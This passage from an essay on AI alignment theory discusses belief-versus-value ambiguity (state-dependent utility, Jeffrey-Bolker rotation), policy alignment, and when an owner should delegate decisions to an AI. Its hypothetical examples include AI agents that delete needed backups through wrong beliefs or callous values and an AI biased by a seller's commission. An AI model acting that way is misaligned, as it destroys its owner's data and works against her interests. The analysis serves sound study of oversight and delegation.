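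Kosoy's more ordinary example is harder to classify. An AI infers its user's wishes from her behaviour, but its model of people is wrong, so it arrives at an entirely wrong goal. Shah thought this AI was not intent-aligned, while Christiano counts the assistant who buys apples as aligned. The difference may be that the assistant would switch to oranges as soon as her employer corrected her, whereas an AI that treats its inferred goal as final would keep pursuing it. But an observer can't tell from the wrong purchase alone which kind of agent made it.

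### When both parts are at fault

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises "specifically in virtue of problems with an AI system's objectives" (quoted in Thorstad 2026, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*). Christiano's mistaken assistant is not misaligned on this definition either, because her objectives are fine. The two definitions differ over an AI with bad goals that never acts on them. Christiano would call it unaligned because of its motives, but it shows no misaligned behaviour in Carlsmith's sense.

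Applying Carlsmith's definition requires knowing what caused an act, and sometimes two faults cause it together. Suppose the true chance that somebody needs the backups is 0.01, and the harm should count as a loss of 999. An agent puts the chance at 0.005 and the loss at 150. It expects 0.995 − 0.75 = 0.245 from deleting the backups, so it deletes them. Correcting only its belief would lower the expected value to −0.51, and correcting only its values would lower it to −4, so either correction would stop the deletion. The deletion therefore arises from problems with both the objective and the world model, and the word "specifically" in the definition doesn't settle which one counts.

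The size of a fault matters too. Thorstad points out that an AI which valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned on many definitions. Nobody needs to fear such an AI, so anyone arguing that misalignment leads to catastrophe has to show that AI systems will be much more misaligned than that.

### Two agents with the same choices

Behaviour alone often can't show whether a belief or a value is at fault. Suppose one agent puts the chance that somebody needs the backups at 1 percent and counts losing them as a loss of 1,000. Another puts the chance at 10 percent and counts the loss as 100. Both expect to lose 10 on average. To make the agents match exactly, let the 10 percent agent also value everything 1.1 times as highly if nobody needs the backups, because 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. If deleting them then brings a gain of g, the two agents expect

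0.99 × g − 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.99g − 10

0.9 × 1.1g − 0.1 × 100 = 0.99g − 10.

Both delete when g is above 10.1 and refrain when it is below.

The same trick works for any number of possible states. Let p(s) be the probability of state s, and u(s, a) the value of act a in that state. The agent picks the act with the highest sum of p(s) × u(s, a). Now choose any other probabilities q(s), with no possible state at zero, and set

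v(s, a) = u(s, a) × p(s) / q(s).

Every product q(s) × v(s, a) equals p(s) × u(s, a), so an agent with beliefs q and values v makes the same choices as one with beliefs p and values u.

New evidence doesn't make the two agents act differently either. Suppose both find an access log that is ten times as likely to exist if somebody needs the backups than if nobody does. The 1 percent agent raises its estimate to 9.2 percent, and the 10 percent agent raises its estimate to 52.6 percent. Both will now delete the backups only for a gain above 101. Their choices still match because Bayes' rule multiplies both agents' odds that somebody needs the backups by the same factor.

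The 10 percent agent has a *state-dependent utility*, meaning that the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world. People often value things this way. A torch is worth more in a power cut, so someone who pays £2 for one might think a power cut has a 2 percent chance and would make the torch worth £100, or that it has a 20 percent chance and would make the torch worth £10. Leonard Savage's proof that choices reveal a unique set of probabilities assumes that an outcome is worth the same in every state.

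The same problem arises in the boat example, without state-dependent values. An agent that weights effort and offsets equally, and falsely believes that a is 0.8 and b is 0.6, uses a control gain of 0.5. An agent that correctly believes both are 1, but cares half as much about offsets as about effort, also uses a gain of 0.5. Both boats move identically, and neither agent sees a reading that contradicts its model. An observer couldn't tell the agent with the false belief from the one with different values, even by watching them forever.

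### Jeffrey-Bolker rotation

In Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, an agent assigns a probability and a value to every statement about the world, including statements about its own actions. The value of a statement is the average value of the ways in which it could be true. Abram Demski (2018), in *Policy Alignment*, uses a result by Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker about such agents, which he calls *Jeffrey-Bolker rotation*. In its simplest form, set the scale of value so that the average over all possibilities is zero, pick a number c, and replace each probability p and value u with

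new probability = p × (1 + c u)

new value = u / (1 + c u).

With c at 0.2, three possible outcomes change as follows:

| Outcome | Probability | Value | New probability | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| neutral | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| bad | 0.2 | −2.5 | 0.1 | −5 |

The new agent thinks the bad outcome is half as likely and twice as bad as the original agent does, but both rank every outcome, and every combination of outcomes, in the same order. For example, "neutral or bad" is worth −1 to the original agent and −1.25 to the new one, and both place it between neutral and bad.

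This ambiguity is narrower than the one from state-dependent utility, because a single number, c, determines all the changes. In the table, c must stay between −1 and 0.4, or the probability of one outcome would reach zero.

Demski gives the example of an agent that cares only about love and seems to ignore evidence that love isn't real. It may think a world without love is extremely unlikely, or it may not care what happens in such a world. He reports that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) use the word "probutility" for probability and utility together, as a reminder that an agent's choices don't reveal the two separately.

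Both ambiguities arise even when the agent is perfectly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also covers agents that plan badly, so it allows many more explanations. For example, the agent might want the backups kept but always choose the action that serves its goals worst. Demski notes that Armstrong is still optimistic about inferring human values, because people already know a lot about each other. They know much less about how an AI reasons and goes wrong.

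If two explanations of an agent's behavior predict the same choices in every possible situation, its safety doesn't depend on which one is right. The difference matters when they predict the same choices only in the situations seen so far. It also matters to engineers who want to change the agent, because they have to decide whether to retrain its values or its beliefs.

### What would tell them apart

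One useful assumption is that some prize is worth the same to the agent in every state. An agent that sees a 1 percent chance that somebody needs the backups would refuse a bet that pays 1 if somebody does and costs 0.05 if nobody does, because it expects to lose about 0.04. An agent that sees a 10 percent chance expects to gain 0.055 and accepts, if money is worth the same to it in both states. But the 10 percent agent described above values everything a tenth as much if somebody needs the backups, so it refuses too.

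Paying the agents for accurate forecasts runs into the same difficulty. Suppose the penalty for a forecast is the square of its error. An agent that believes 10 percent, but cares a tenth as much about penalties in the state where somebody needs the backups, does best by reporting

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99) = 1 percent.

It gives the same answer as the agent that really believes 1 percent.

The corrections that researchers tried on agents after the 2026 incidents assume that an agent which already knows the truth learns nothing from hearing it. The callous agent, for example, knows that the chance of harm is 0.01 but counts the harm as a loss of only 50. If it treated the owner's statement of that chance as new evidence, strong enough to raise an estimate from 0.0005 to 0.01, it would raise its own estimate from 0.01 to 0.17 and stop deleting backups. The assumption is reasonable, because it would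 be odd for an agent to raise its estimate after hearing that same estimate repeated.

Evidence from inside the agent could help more. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith distinguishes between checking an AI's output and checking the process that produced it. An engineer can check the boat's process by reading the beliefs (a and b) and values (q and r) in its controller. Nobody designed neural networks to store beliefs and values in separate places, and the tool Anthropic used to read its models' internal activity gave only weak evidence about their beliefs.

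A better test would look for an internal quantity that behaves like a probability. It should rise and fall with the evidence and keep the same value when researchers give the agent a different goal. Changing it directly should also affect decisions about large and small stakes in the same proportions as a change in probability would. This result wouldn't prove that the quantity is a belief, since someone could still invent state-dependent values that fit the same choices. But a single belief would explain choices under many unrelated goals much more simply than a separate adjustment for each goal.

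### Acting on the operator's beliefs

Demski concludes that an assistant shouldn't always try to separate a person's beliefs from her values. Most proposals for learning values have the AI learn what she wants and then pursue it using the AI's own beliefs. He instead proposes *policy alignment*, in which the AI chooses the act that she would expect to turn out best, by her own beliefs and values, given what the AI knows.

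The two designs differ when the AI and the person disagree about facts. Suppose the AI is confident that a plan would serve her values, but she is confident that it would be a disaster, and there is no time to find out who is right. An AI that has perfectly learned her values carries out the plan, but a policy-aligned AI doesn't, because she wouldn't want it to.

One commenter objected that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy its owner a ticket, even if she doesn't know what it knows and so would rather it didn't. Demski replied that if she thinks the AI's beliefs about lottery tickets are reliable, she will want it to buy tickets when it is confident, and a policy-aligned AI will do so. She has no reason to want that if she thinks its beliefs are unreliable.

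This protects her from an AI with a bad world model only if she distrusts it where she should. If she trusts its judgement about backups and that judgement is wrong, the AI deletes them under either design. The AI still needs its own beliefs, at least about what she believes and wants, and Demski acknowledges that these can be wrong.

### When to delegate a decision

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) works out how much an owner must trust an AI before she hands decisions to it. It starts with an AI that shares her values and may differ from her only in its beliefs. A theorem by Kevin Dorst and colleagues shows that she should let this AI make every possible decision for her if and only if she *totally trusts* it. This means that whenever she learns that the AI expects some quantity to be at least t, she also comes to expect it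 to be at least t. This must hold for every quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the profit from a deal.

Herrmann and colleagues then let the values differ as well. Under some further assumptions, including that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and values, they prove a similar result. Suppose the owner learned exactly what the AI believes and values. If there is even one pair of acts where she would then prefer one to the other and the AI wouldn't, there is some decision she shouldn't delegate to it. So an AI that likes green tea slightly too much fails this test, although it could safely make most decisions.

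The condition for particular decisions is much weaker. In one of their examples, the owner thinks that rain is 50 percent likely, and someone will offer her a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. She doesn't yet know the price. Her AI shares her values and will put the chance of rain at either 60 or 40 percent. She thinks it is badly underconfident. In her view, it always rains when the AI gives 60 percent and never rains when it gives 40. The AI buys the ticket when its forecast is above the price:

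| Price | Average gain if she decides alone | Average gain if the AI decides | Average gain if she hears the forecast and decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

At every price, delegating is at least as good for her as deciding alone, and it is better between 0.40 and 0.60. But she would disagree with some of the AI's choices. At a price of 0.90, an AI that forecasts 60 percent refuses the ticket, while she would buy it if she knew the forecast.

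With a small change to the bet, this disagreement affects whether she should delegate. Suppose the price is 0.90 and the seller cancels the sale unless the AI's forecast is 60 percent. If she decides alone, she buys, because she expects a sale to go through only when it is going to rain, and her average gain is 0.05. The AI would turn the ticket down, so she does better by not delegating. The theorem about every decision has to cover unusual bets like this one, which is why its conditions are so strict.

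The rain bet also shows how much misalignment good information can make up for. Suppose the price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The owner gains 0.125 on average if she decides alone and 0.17 if the AI decides. If the seller pays the AI a commission of 0.15 per ticket, the AI buys whenever its forecast plus 0.15 is above the price. The owner's average gain then falls to 0.159, which is still better than deciding alone, although she loses by delegating at prices between 0.50 and 0.55. If the commission rises above 0.30, the AI's misalignment costs her more than its information is worth, and she should stop delegating.

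Herrmann and colleagues give an example in which it does. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. She always opens it and gains 2 on average. Bob learns one number that isn't in the box. If he were unbiased, he could use this to bring her 2.33 on average. But he is equally likely to overvalue opening the box by 4 or undervalue it by 3, so he brings her only 1.92 on average.

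An agent's *reach*, the range of opportunities it can act on, can matter more than its beliefs or its values. In another example, Alice has three boxes and Bob has the same three plus two better ones. If each available box is equally likely to come up, her average gain is two thirds and his is 1.9. Bob could keep up to about 1.2 per box for himself and Alice would still do better with him than alone. Greater reach can also give an agent access to much worse outcomes, as it did for the agents whose internet connection was open by mistake.

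This framework requires the owner to assign probabilities to what the AI believes and values. For the decisions she is delegating, a record of the AI's choices and their results is often enough, even if she can't tell whether its errors come from its beliefs or its values. But a record of familiar decisions is a poor guide to unfamiliar ones, especially if the AI's greater reach leads it to decisions nobody has faced before. Herrmann and colleagues also assume that both the owner and the AI maximise expected value, which today's AI models often don't.

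### How far the separation principle applies

Most of these arguments have a counterpart among the conditions that let engineers design an estimator and a controller separately:

| Argument | Condition in control theory | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| A well-meaning agent's mistakes stay small (Shah) | The cost is quadratic, and feedback corrects errors | Exact for the boat, unproved for AI agents |
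| A flawed world model makes a well-meant plan catastrophic (Kosoy) | The model is correct | Close |
| Helping people can change their values (Dai) | The cost function is known and fixed | An analogy |
| A helpful imitation misuses an oracle (Dai) | A single decision maker remembers everything | An analogy |
| Delegating every decision requires agreement on all of them (Herrmann and colleagues) | The result holds for every choice of cost weights | An analogy |

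Kosoy's example closely matches the backwards propeller example. In both, the agent plans well using a false model, and greater skill at planning doesn't help. However, the boat's agent gave the truth no weight, while Alpha may only give it too little.

The theorem doesn't cover Dai's worry about values, because a push moves the boat without changing where the owner wants it to be. An engineer could add the owner's changing wishes to the state, but she would then need a model of how the agent's actions change them, and nobody has a reliable one. The oracle example resembles Witsenhausen's two pilots because one part acts on information that the other lacks. But the pilots share a goal, and the danger is that the oracle may start to pursue a different one.

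In a comment on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Kosoy also argued that researchers cannot treat learning a world model and deciding what to do with it as separate problems, because what a model means depends on how the agent learns it.

She gave the example of Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put $1,000 in an open box, and has put $1 million in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take the closed box alone. An agent that reasons only about physical causes takes both boxes, since nothing it does now can change what is in them. But if the agent plays many times and learns from the results, it finds that taking only the closed box brings $1 million and taking both brings $1,000, so it settles on the closed box. Its model now contains a "cause" that isn't physical. Demski, who disagreed with her about other parts of the problem, agreed that learning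 and deciding belong together.

The boat avoids this difficulty because both halves of its design use x to mean the distance from the mark. The estimator passes the controller one number, x̂, which is the right number whatever weights the owner puts on offsets and effort. Nobody has found anything comparable to pass between motivation and competence. Shah conceded to Dai that researchers couldn't yet specify motivation precisely enough for someone to solve competence without knowing the details of how motivation was solved.

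The two divisions also separate different things. Christiano's definition separates values from everything else, whereas the boat's controller depends on both the owner's values and a model of the world. One team can choose the weights q and r without knowing anything about the engine. But it can't tell from those weights whether the boat will stay near its mark, because if the propeller is on backwards, any weights that make the agent push at all will make it drive the boat further away.
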